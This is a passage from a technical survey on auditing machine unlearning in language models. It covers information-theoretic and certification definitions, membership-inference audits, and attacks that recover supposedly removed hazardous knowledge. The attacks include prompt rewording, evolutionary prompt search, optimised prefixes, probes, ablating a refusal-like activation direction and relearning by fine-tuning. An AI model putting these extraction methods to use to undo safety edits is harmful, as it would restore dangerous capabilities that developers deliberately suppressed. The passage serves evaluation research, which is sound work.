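where E is the average over cases and "inf" is the lowest value the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing X, compared with seeing nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Let X be a model's activations and Y a choice between two equally likely answers. If no linear classifier can predict Y from X better than chance, X has no usable information about Y for linear classifiers. If the best small neural network is right 90% of the time, and its confidence matches its accuracy, X has about 0.53 bits of usable information for small networks. If any predictor is allowed, usable information equals the mutual information between X and Y.

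The subtraction also discounts extractors that have the answer built in. A rule that always prints "1948" does equally well without the activations, so it adds no usable information. A more elaborate rule might identify the question from the activations and supply an answer learned elsewhere. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of the measure that counts only what one source adds to another. An auditor could use it to measure what the activations add to the text of the question.

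Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, but Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for estimating usable information from samples. For typical families of rules, halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The family limits only which rules the observer may use, not the data and computation needed to find a good one. An extraction budget, which limits the queries, data, computation and model access that an extractor may use, covers both.

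The verdict on an unlearned model can depend on what the observer can see. A theorem in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* concerns a language model's last step, which computes a score for each token from the activations and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the activations encode an answer along a direction that shifts all the scores equally, an observer who sees only the output can't detect that information, but one who sees the activations may.

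The theorem also gives a minimum for the information in the activations, ½ log(1 + N/τ²), where N measures the spread of the signal that depends on the answer and τ² is the variance of the noise along the same direction. If N is three times τ², the activations hold at least one bit, regardless of the output. In experiments, models unlearned with RMU leaked information to probes that generate text, although RMU had resisted linear probes well.

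Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the information that limited observers can extract from a model before and after unlearning about whether a text belonged to the forget set. Information found only in the original model counts as unlearned, and information shared by both models is "residual knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they train a simple classifier on each model's activations and push the two classifiers to make the same predictions. The estimate is a lower bound, since a stronger classifier might find more.

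A linear probe could still identify forget-set texts, which included news articles and invented author profiles, after every major unlearning method tested. Because the probe might recognise the texts' topic or style, an auditor would also need to try it on a model that never saw the forget set.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define epiplexity as the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from a dataset. It excludes data that only look random to that learner, such as the output of a good pseudorandom generator. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss (prediction error) curve and its final level. This estimate could indicate how much a model learned from a forget set, but not which abilities it gained.

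### Indistinguishable from a retrained model

The natural ideal for deleting records is the model the developer would have had without them. Training is random, so two retraining runs on the same data produce different weights. The definition compares how likely unlearning and retraining are to produce any given model. It comes from differential privacy, a standard for limiting what published results reveal about any one person. Guo and colleagues were among the first to apply it to unlearning, in 2020.

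Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, state it as follows. Let M be the model produced by training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set. Let R be a model produced by a reference procedure that sees only the retain set. The unlearning algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ and Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M ∈ S] + δ.

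When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce every model with the same probability. Larger values allow the probabilities to differ. For example, let S be the set of models from which a particular attack recovers a fact, and suppose the attack works on 2% of retrained models. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, it works on at most about 2.2% of unlearned models. If ε is 5, e^ε is about 148, so the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing about this attack.

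Hsu, Niroula and colleagues note in *The Unseen Threat* (2026) that the guarantee still holds after any later processing of the model. It therefore covers probes, fine-tuning and attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a list of failed extractors cannot do. The guarantee is hard to prove because most certified methods require a convex loss (a training error shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks do not have. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of methods with guarantees for nonconvex losses.

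The guarantee also describes a procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a single set of weights. Developers may be able to forge training histories. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats each inspection as a hypothesis test of whether the developer trained the model without the forget set or trained it on everything and then unlearned the forget set. Repeating the test on one model may add little because the errors can be correlated.

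*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) connects this approach to mutual information. Its measure compares the model's behaviour on the retain data alone with its behaviour on the retain and forget data combined. The lower the mutual information, the less accurately even an ideal detector can tell the two behaviours apart. The method therefore targets only what the forget set adds to the retain set.

### Testing by membership inference

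Most empirical tests of data removal use membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a record was in the training data. If the attacker fails on the forget set, the evaluator counts that data as forgotten. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) shows that the raw scores can be misleading. In one comparison on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, an approximate method scored 0.488 and retraining only 0.479, although retraining removes the data by construction.

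They replace the raw score with a game modelled on those that cryptographers use to define security:

1. The evaluator randomly divides a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size.
2. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set.
3. The adversary receives the unlearned model and records drawn from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which.

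The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it guesses "test set" for records from the test set and for records from the forget set, averaged over all possible divisions of the data. Unlearning Quality is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient adversary can achieve.

Retraining always scores 1. If an adversary tends to guess that blurry photographs come from the forget set, this bias cancels out across all the divisions, because each photograph is in the forget set as often as in the test set. Trying every division would be impractical, so Tu and colleagues use a SWAP test, which uses one division and a second with the forget and test sets swapped. Two unrelated random divisions would not work, because an adversary could achieve an advantage of 1 even against retraining.

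An (ε, δ) guarantee limits the advantage to 2 × (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)). When ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the limit is about 0.10, so the quality is at least 0.90. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the limit is above 1 and no longer constrains the advantage. Tu and colleagues found that quality fell as ε rose in models trained with differential privacy, as predicted. But they used ε values of 50 and above, where the theorem gives no protection, so the trend they found is an empirical result.

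Without differential privacy, retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method scored 0.888. A model that had unlearned nothing still scored 0.587. Tu and colleagues attribute that last score partly to weak adversaries, since existing attacks judge each record separately. A better attack could only lower the scores, so a high score is weak evidence that the data was removed.

Averages can also hide records that are easy to detect. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) attack vulnerable records individually. They ask separately whether an attacker can tell a forgotten record from one the model never saw, and whether the model treats the forgotten record as a retrained model would. Their attack identified up to 54% of targeted seven-token sequences, with a 1% false-alarm rate, against one method based on gradient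 ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set worse.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, find that the attacks themselves can label forgotten records as unseen even when those records still carry traces of training. An attacker usually trains a classifier to distinguish training records from unseen ones, then applies it to forgotten records. But unlearning can push forgotten records into a region of the model's feature space where neither kind lies. Sun and colleagues instead estimate the mixture of training and unseen records that best matches the features of the forgotten ones. This avoids training a classifier, but it may not solve the problem they found, because forgotten records that resemble neither kind need not resemble a mixture of both.

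*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) considers a developer who wants to deceive the auditor by passing output tests while keeping the original internal representations. It proposes comparing activations before and after unlearning to check whether they change more on the forget set than on similar retained data. The check assumes that the activations the auditor sees come from the submitted model.

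### Auditing a claimed guarantee

Sarmasarkar and colleagues use membership inference to test claims about ε. They divide possible forget data into batches, include a random half of the batches in training, and then unlearn that half. The auditor guesses from the resulting model which batches were used in training. If the guesses are right much more often than chance over repeated runs, ε must be above a certain value. Because the audit gives only this lower bound, it can show that a claimed guarantee is false but can't prove that it holds.

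On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, fine-tuning a model on the retain set gave a lower bound of 81.5 for ε when the forget set was random. A method based on second derivatives of the loss gave a bound of 142.5. That method's certificate applies to convex losses, but the tested network's loss was not convex.

The audit gave low bounds for methods with valid certificates, but also for some with very weak guarantees. For one certified method, the bound was about zero even when the promised ε was 100,000. Gradient ascent on the forget set, which has no certificate, had a bound of 79.5 on CIFAR-100 but only 0.17 on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The low figure may reflect the weakness of the attack more than the quality of the unlearning.

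Testing only the original forget records can also miss knowledge that shows up on slightly altered versions of them. Hsu and colleagues made tiny changes to forgotten CIFAR-10 photographs and looked for altered versions that the unlearned model recognised more often than a retrained one did. They found this "residual knowledge" in over 7% of the forget set. For a language model, the equivalent might be a paraphrased question.

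They also prove that a guarantee can weaken for altered inputs designed against one particular model. With probability 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), the ratio between the two models' probabilities can exceed e^(2ε). If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, this probability is about 1 in 5,000, so the theoretical loss is small for a strong guarantee. A second theorem shows that disagreement near a record is almost inevitable in high dimensions, but it assumes that the models agree on at most half of all inputs. The photographs are better evidence of a practical problem than either theorem.

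### The fit with hazardous capabilities

Retraining is a good baseline only if the developer can list what the model should not have learned. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, leaving out documents cannot target a pattern learned across many sources, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Suppose a developer excludes 10,000 virology papers and retrains from scratch. If textbooks in the retain set cover the same methods, ε and δ are both zero and the model is as dangerous as before. The model would also get a perfect score on a membership test. Similarly, Deeb and Roger reject membership inference as a measure for preventing misuse because it tests whether a document was in the training data, not whether the model knows a fact.

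The zero mutual information definition does not require naming documents, but it applies only to questions whose answers could have been different. A founding year could have been different, but it is unclear what it would mean for a laboratory technique to work differently while the rest of biology stayed the same. Because some WMDP questions tested skills and others relied on the same facts as one another, Deeb and Roger filtered the dataset before using it.

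Extractability defines the target by tasks and checkable answers, so it doesn't matter which documents taught the capability. Its reference model must lack the capability, and a model trained without a particular forget set may still have it.

| Definition | What it demands | What it can certify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero information | The weights carry no information about the answer | Nobody can beat guessing from the weights alone | Skills, guessable facts, and answers recoverable with outside material |
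| Indistinguishability from retraining | Unlearning and retraining produce nearly the same distribution of models | Every attack works about as well on a retrained model | Capabilities that the retain set also teaches |
| Extractability | Recovery costs about as much as teaching a model that never had the capability | Suppression, if a cheap extractor succeeds; resistance to the extractors tried, if they fail | Untried extractors, and information that may become accessible later |

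## Extraction without retraining: prompts, probes and edited activations

A tester can look for a lost capability by rewording questions, reading the model's activations or editing them while the model runs. These methods don't change the weights, so the test cannot teach the missing material back to the model. Any correct answer must come from the model, the extractor (the prompt, probe or edit) or luck. Each kind of extractor can produce a false success in a different way.

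| Extractor | Access | Main cost | How it could succeed on a model that lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Chat, sometimes full outputs | Queries | The prompt contains the answer, or one of many tries is a lucky guess |
| Probes | Activations | Labelled questions for training a classifier | The classifier learns the answers itself |
| Vocabulary readouts | Activations and the model's final layer | One run per question | The tester reports the luckiest layer |
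| Activation edits | The weights, sometimes those of the original model too | A set of contrasting prompts | The edit brings in information from the original model |

### Rewording the question

The easiest way to extract supposedly unlearned knowledge is to ask the same question in a different form. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight unlearning methods and three model families. They rewrote WMDP's biology questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed technical terms, and put blocks of unrelated text before them.

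One method, ELM, cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. Putting unrelated Hindi text in front of each question raised it to 57.3%, while English or Latin text raised it only to about 39%. The Hindi text also raised the accuracy of three other models edited with ELM, to between 47% and 59%. This is strong evidence of suppression, because the added text was the same for every question and contained no biology, so it could not have supplied the answers. The attack took one query per question.

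Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU removes knowledge robustly because models edited with it stayed near 30% accuracy however the questions were worded. Results from other extractors contradict this, and even the team's own results hint that some knowledge remains. The RMU model gave a valid letter for only 37% of the original questions, but 39% of those answers were correct. On the rest, the letter it ranked highest was correct 25% of the time, no better than chance. Four other methods also resisted rewording, but they had lowered the models' general exam scores, so some of that resistance may come from damage to the model.

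In *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) used a helper model that retained knowledge of the Harry Potter books to generate questions for an unlearned model. The helper answers a question from the forget set step by step. The attacker turns each step into a new question, removes near-duplicates and irrelevant questions, and asks the unlearned model the rest. Some of these questions are about the forgotten fact itself, while others are about related facts or something that implies it. The attack needs only chat access to the unlearned model and a helper with the relevant knowledge.

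On a Llama model unlearned with Opt-Out, 62.5% of the direct questions extracted the answer, as did 35% of those that implied the fact and 20% of the indirect ones. The overall rate was 43% for Llama and 30% for Mistral. These figures come from the results table, but the paper's abstract attributes the 62.5% to another method, WHP, for which the table lists an overall rate of 34%. With UnStar, the most resistant method, 13% of the questions extracted answers from Mistral.

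Some of these successes are doubtful. Sinha and colleagues report a 100% failure rate for RMU, but they counted gibberish as a failure of unlearning. When asked about the platform where Harry catches his train, the RMU model produced a long string of animal names, which shows that the model is damaged but recovers no fact. They also scored many replies by searching for keywords such as "Hogwarts", although some of the questions contain that word, so a model could match a keyword by repeating the question. Testing a model not trained on the books with the same questions would have shown how often this happens.

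### Searching for a prompt that works

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski et al., 2026) automated the rewording with an evolutionary search. One language model writes variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how much of the hidden answer each reply reveals. The search keeps the highest-scoring variants and rewrites them for the next round, using up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the unlearned model assigns to the correct letter.

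The search covered 100 WMDP biology questions and six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A comparison run drew 1,000 replies per question without using the scores to improve the prompt.

| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 replies, no feedback | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL (trains the model to say it doesn't know) | 32% | 66% | 93% |
| UNDIAL (trains the model on its own outputs with the target answers marked down) | 26% | 51% | 85% |
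| IDKDPO (trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the answer) | 28% | 58% | 69% |
| NPO (penalises the answer, relative to the original model) | 25% | 44% | 60% |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 22% | 26% | 33% |
| GradDiff (worsens predictions on the forget set and improves them on the retain set) | 21% | 24% | 31% |

A 93% recovery rate may overstate what the model still knew, because the search counts a question as recovered if any of its prompts works. A model that knows nothing still picks some letter, and if its choice changed at random with each rewording, ten rewordings would produce the right letter at least once 94% of the time. The knowledge error of this test could therefore be far above 25%. Real models are less erratic, since the search barely beat chance against GradDiff and SimNPO. But the error may differ between models, and the main results include no model that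 never learned the material. The model writing the prompts is also given the hidden answer, so its prompts may contain hints.

Lucky guesses are less of a problem when the model has to write out an answer. The TOFU benchmark consists of 4,000 such questions about 200 invented authors. Ordinary models have no information about these authors, so researchers first train a model on all the biographies and then make it unlearn some. On 400 TOFU questions, Rybak and colleagues' search recovered between 8% of the answers (after unlearning with GradDiff) and 60% (after SimNPO), while asking the original questions recovered less than 5%. SimNPO was the least resistant method here, although it had been one of the two most resistant on the biology questions.

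In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on 40 TOFU questions with eight styles of prompt, such as role-play, appeals to authority and sentences for the model to complete. Average success rates ranged from 72.8% against NPO to 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning. By the benchmark's usual measure, the unlearned models had seemed close to a model trained without the data about the two TOFU authors.

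Those success rates depend heavily on the scoring. Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person checked ten replies and agreed with the scorer on seven. In two of the other cases the scorer had counted a plausible wrong answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real one. Rybak and colleagues used a much stricter scorer, which treated replies rated around 0.8 as no leak, and recovered only 16.5% of TOFU answers from a model edited with RMU. The models and forget sets also differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 16.5% and 84.3% comes from the scoring. Running the attack on a model trained without the two authors would have shown how often the scorer counts a plausible invention as a leak.

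Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages without adversarial wording. Only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks, and none did in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. But for this test they measured word overlap with a reference answer, which could miss a correct reply in another script unless someone translated it back first. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that translation fails to extract unlearned information.

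All these attackers know which questions to ask, but *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that they may not need to. Some unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the forget set, and the pattern of refusals reveals what the set contains. With chat access and the retain set, Au and colleagues identified every forgotten person or thing and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, using up to 99.7% fewer queries than simple trial and error. The attack recovers no answers, so it doesn't show that the knowledge remains, but an attacker can use it to find out what to ask about.

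### How much of the answer came from the prompt

With access to the weights, a tester can choose a prompt token by token. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for a single string that would help the RMU version of Zephyr-7B answer any biology question it preceded. They tuned the string on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the RMU version had not. It raised the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 53.9%. Anyone can then use the string in an ordinary chat, without access to the weights.

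Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that such a string is long enough to hold the answers. Each of its 100 tokens comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can hold about 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so they estimate that 55% accuracy on 1,300 questions requires 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The true requirement is lower, because guessing alone gets 25% right. By the standard formula for compressing data with errors, about 370 bits, or 25 tokens, are enough.

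The string has room for the answers, but that doesn't show that it contains them. The correct options to the six tuning questions amount to only 12 bits. The answers to more than 1,200 other questions would have had to enter the string some other way, perhaps through the original model, whose activations helped guide the search.

To test this possibility directly, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology questions, then used seven of the questions to tune a string on that model. When they gave the string to the ordinary version of the model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the string carried information about the test, but it may instead have helped the ordinary model use information it already contained. Testing a string tuned on a model that had not memorised the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

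They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on the information an attack may add. One way to enforce such a limit is to measure how short a prompt can be. Adversarial compression, a measure that some of the same researchers had helped devise, looks for the shortest prompt x that makes a model M produce a text y word for word:

compression ratio = |y| / |x|, where x is the shortest prompt such that M(x) = y.

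The bars stand for length in tokens. If a 10-token prompt produces a 40-token passage, the ratio is 4, and the prompt is too short to have spelled out the passage, so the model must have supplied the rest. Any model may be able to predict some of it, as in a list of the months, so it is best to compare the ratio with that of a reference model. A high ratio shows that the model has memorised the passage, but a low ratio shows little, because a model can know a fact without being able to recite a particular sentence about it.

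The ratio is useless for a multiple-choice answer, since no prompt is shorter than one letter. For WMDP, Feng and colleagues therefore counted a success when the added text stayed below a length limit they set for each task. They compared Zephyr-7B with its RMU and NPO versions on 100 questions from each of the three subjects. Unlearning made little difference when the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three, but both methods seemed to work well when the letter had to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate on two of the subjects, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

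### Counting queries

Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of containing the forgotten answer. A tester who asks once will almost always record a failure, but 100 replies have a 63% chance of containing the answer at least once. If q is the chance for a single reply, the chance over k replies is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Probabilistic extraction measures how this chance grows with k, or how many queries it takes to reach a chosen probability. The test therefore accounts for an attacker who can make a thousand queries. This resembles Bellare and Goldreich's definition, in which a prover that rarely succeeds still has knowledge, but the extractor needs more time to extract it.

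The curve also shows how successes are spread across questions. One Llama-2-7B model, edited with a method called LUNAR to forget a set of invented contracts, answered about 5% of questions on the first try and about 30% within 16 tries. If every question had the same 5% chance on each try, the model would have answered 56% within 16 tries. Some questions must therefore have been much easier to recover than others.

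Repeated queries help only an attacker who can recognise the right reply. An attacker can test a password on a login page, but a list of a thousand possible laboratory steps may be no more useful than a textbook. If a scorer who knows the answer guides the search, each score reveals information about it. Two bits are enough to identify the answer to a four-option question, so limiting queries cannot make that design safe. It is better to let the extractor tune its prompts on some questions, fix them, and then measure recovery on held-out questions with a set number of tries. The prompts can then carry over a general technique, but not the answers to the held-out questions.

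### Probes and what they learn

A linear probe checks whether an answer is present in the activations even if the model doesn't give it. The tester runs the model on many questions, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each set with the correct option. A classifier then learns one weight for each pair of activation value and option. For a new question, it multiplies the activations by these weights, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Training a classifier takes little computation, so testers usually train one for every layer.

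A probe can be highly accurate because the knowledge is still in the model's activations or because the probe learned it from the labelled questions. Zephyr-7B has 4,096 activation values per token, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of 1,000 questions, including a random one. Accuracy on the training questions therefore doesn't show whether the model kept the knowledge, and testers have to measure accuracy on held-out questions.

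Control tasks provide a further check by using invented labels that the model cannot know. For instance, the tester might assign each virus a random letter that stays the same wherever the virus appears. A probe that predicts these letters well on new questions must have memorised them from its training examples. If it scores 60% on the real answers and 55% on the invented ones, only the 5-point difference, known as selectivity, is evidence of anything beyond memorising. Selectivity tends to be higher for simple probes than for powerful ones.

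A probe might also learn some real biology from its training questions, or learn that the longest option is often right. Training the same probe on a reference model will reveal this, but a control task with random labels won't, because random labels don't reflect biology or option length. If the probe scores 45% on the reference model and 60% on the unlearned model, the 15-point difference is the evidence that the unlearned model kept some knowledge.

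Vocabulary readouts require no training, so they cannot learn the answers themselves. The tester applies the model's last step, which scores each token, to the activations of an earlier layer and sees which answer ranks highest. This misses answers that the earlier layer encodes differently from the last one. Reporting the best of 32 layers also inflates the score slightly.

### Why probes missed what RMU had left

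Łucki and colleagues ran a vocabulary readout and several other extractors on three edited versions of Zephyr-7B. One used RMU, one used NPO, and the third used DPO, a common way to train a model to refuse. Their scores on WMDP biology were:

| Extractor | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Vocabulary readout, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
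| Deleting a few weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing a direction from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The original model scored 64.4% without any extractor. Removing a direction restored all of the accuracy lost to RMU, which was the easiest of the three methods to undo. RMU had nevertheless ranked best on the readout, which recovered almost nothing, and Jang and colleagues found nothing meaningful with linear probes at any layer of an RMU model.

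The difference arises because RMU disturbs the activations, so the answer to a biology question may never form in the layers that the probe reads. The weights can still produce the answer if something stops the disturbance. A failed probe therefore shows that a certain kind of classifier could not find the answer in those activations on those inputs, but not whether the weights still hold it.

ELM is a second example. Probes of an ELM model did poorly on the original questions but did well after Jang and colleagues added the Hindi text, even though the weights hadn't changed. Auditors who rely on probes should therefore repeat them under every prompt and edit that changes how the model handles the topic.

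Recovered multiple-choice scores don't establish that a model can write correct answers. When Feng and colleagues judged the RMU model by the answers it wrote instead of the letters it ranked, the optimised text produced only 26.3% accuracy. Łucki and colleagues found that some strings restored fluent conversation but often with wrong answers, and that the strings with the best exam scores did not always make the model usable. Picking the right letter shows that information about the answer survived, but an attacker who wants an explanation may need a better extractor.

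Unlike the other techniques, deleting weights changes the model, but it adds nothing. Łucki and colleagues zeroed the weights they identified as important for the hazardous questions but not for general ones. These made up only 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model and 2.4% in the DPO model. Accuracy rose by at least 10 points for all three methods, which suggests that a small part of each network was suppressing the knowledge.

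### Removing a single direction

An activation edit changes the intermediate numbers as the model runs. If unlearning pushes them in a consistent direction whenever a forbidden topic comes up, the tester can find that direction and cancel the push. This takes three steps:

1. Average the activations at one layer over prompts that trigger the unlearning, and again over prompts that don't.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction d.
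3. During each run, replace the activations h with h − (h · d)d, where h · d measures how far h extends along d.

The edit removes the part of the activation h that lies along the direction d and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a single direction controls much of a chat model's tendency to refuse requests.

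Łucki and colleagues compared the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous questions to find a separate direction to remove at each layer. Removing these directions produced the 64.7% for RMU, and the model's score on general exam questions stayed at about 57%. An earlier attempt with one direction for all layers had reached 54.2%. NPO resisted the edit better, at 45.1%, but its general score fell from 52.1% to 45.6%, so the edit had disrupted more than the unlearning.

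The recovered answers might come from the original model, since the attack uses it and it still has the knowledge. This is unlikely, because the same few directions apply to every question and would have to carry a thousand separate answers. A stronger test finds the direction from the unlearned model alone, as the attack on LUNAR did.

LUNAR retrains one matrix in one layer so that questions about the forget set lead to activations that normally produce "I don't know". The LUNAR paper reports that the method withstood several attacks that used full access to the model, including vocabulary readouts. In a test on a Llama-2-7B model that had unlearned invented contracts, comparing its weights with the original's showed that nearly all of the change acted along one direction. Removing that direction raised first-try accuracy from about 5% to 100%.

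An attacker without the original model could find nearly the same direction by comparing, at each of the 32 layers, average activations for prompts the model refused and prompts it answered. Layer 22, the one LUNAR had changed, stood out clearly. The direction found there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the true one, where 1 means identical. Subtracting it at half strength recovered 45% of the answers. At greater strength the model wrote nonsense, and at lower strength it gave believable but false answers.

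This is good evidence of suppression, because a list of refused and answered prompts contains none of the missing facts. But the evidence covers only one edited layer and a small set of synthetic contracts. Spreading the change over several layers might make the direction harder to find, and knowledge from pretraining may be stored more widely than facts taught in a short extra training phase.

### Several extractors on the same model

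RMU shows that an audit using only one technique can be badly wrong about a model. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied five kinds of prompt attack and an activation edit to the same set of unlearned models. For the edit, they added noise to the words that name the forgotten subject, measured the average change in activations, and fed that change back in while the model wrote its answer. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by the share of the reference answer's words that it contained in the right order.

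| Unlearned model | Before unlearning | After | Told to play an obedient role | Shown example answers | Optimised input | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Harry Potter | 0.973 | 0.568 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.713 | 0.650 |
| Llama-3, 30 famous people, trained to refuse | 0.794 | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.664 | 0.525 |
| Llama-3, 30 famous people, gradient ascent | 0.794 | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.437 | 0.538 |
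| Llama-2, ten invented authors, NPO | 0.732 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.251 | 0.304 | 0.266 |

The best extractor depends on how the developer unlearned the material. A simple instruction fully restored the model that had learned to refuse. The same instruction lowered the score of the model trained with gradient ascent, while the activation edit nearly doubled that model's score. An auditor with only chat prompts would have judged gradient ascent far more secure than it was.

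Almost none of the attacks worked on TOFU's invented authors. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the developer had the exact text that taught the model those facts, which developers rarely have for knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger likewise warn that tests on facts taught in an extra training phase may overstate how well unlearning holds up. A failed attack on TOFU is therefore weak evidence that unlearning works on virology knowledge.

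Chen and colleagues drew 50 random replies to each question from the model that had learned to refuse. The average score was 0.441, but the best reply to each question averaged 0.922. For the invented authors, the best replies averaged only 0.501. One weakness of the scoring is that longer replies have more chances to include the right words. Llama-3 scored 0.869 after unlearning 30 people with NPO, up from 0.794. The Harry Potter test also had only 35 questions, chosen because the original and unlearned models differed on them.

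*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tests a wider range of attacks, five through the input and six that tamper with the model itself. Every unlearning method tested on WMDP biology failed against at least one attack, and fine-tuning was especially effective. In a separate study, Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to recover 88% of models' pre-unlearning accuracy on facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

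## Recovering knowledge by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can undo an edit even when prompts and probes fail to recover the knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on just five samples from the retain set. Its score on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had before unlearning. A model cannot learn hundreds of biology answers from five samples, so most of that knowledge must still have been in its weights.

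A relearning attack fine-tunes an unlearned model to recover knowledge it supposedly lost. Fine-tuning tends to recover at least as much as any other known extractor, but its results are the easiest to misread because training can also teach the model knowledge it had not retained. The attack therefore counts as extraction only if the training data could not have supplied the answers.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

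Deeb and Roger solved this problem in 2024 by keeping the facts they tested out of the training data. Their test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that are independent, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. Divide them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

Suppose a model has been edited to unlearn the dates of several hundred historical events. If the edit only made the model withhold the dates, fine-tuning it on the dates in T may also restore those in V. If the edit removed the dates from the weights, fine-tuning on T does not help the model recover the dates in V, because the year of one event gives almost no information about the year of another.

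Deeb and Roger used four datasets, each with five splits of 157 questions. Four splits formed T and the fifth formed V.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that T and V cover different subjects | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, chosen to overlap as little as possible | Pretraining |
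| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | An extra training phase |

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff, and training the model on randomly chosen wrong answers. The model unlearned the facts from plain sentences, but they used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test. For the main comparison, they used only edits that lowered accuracy on the retain set by 5% or less. They summarised each result as

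recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format doesn't count as recovered knowledge. Every recovery rate was above 88%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. On Years, accuracy on V was still high after retraining, even when the RMU edit was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

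The recovery rate is a ratio of raw accuracies, so correct guesses inflate it. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing would score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, which is about 80% of the way from guessing to the original score. Most of the knowledge has come back, but less than the 88% suggests. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points because V is small.

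Deeb and Roger describe their test in terms of information, but it also follows the cryptographers' rule that an extractor must not have the answer built in. Fine-tuning on V would break that rule. They instead fine-tune on T, whose facts don't help with V, so any accuracy on V above chance must come from the model's weights.

Running the attack on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays tested whether they were independent. The attack reached at most 31.2% accuracy, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the excess probably comes from reporting the best result over several training settings. This model is a true reference model, which takes little compute to obtain when the facts are invented. For facts learned in pretraining, it would require repeating pretraining without them.

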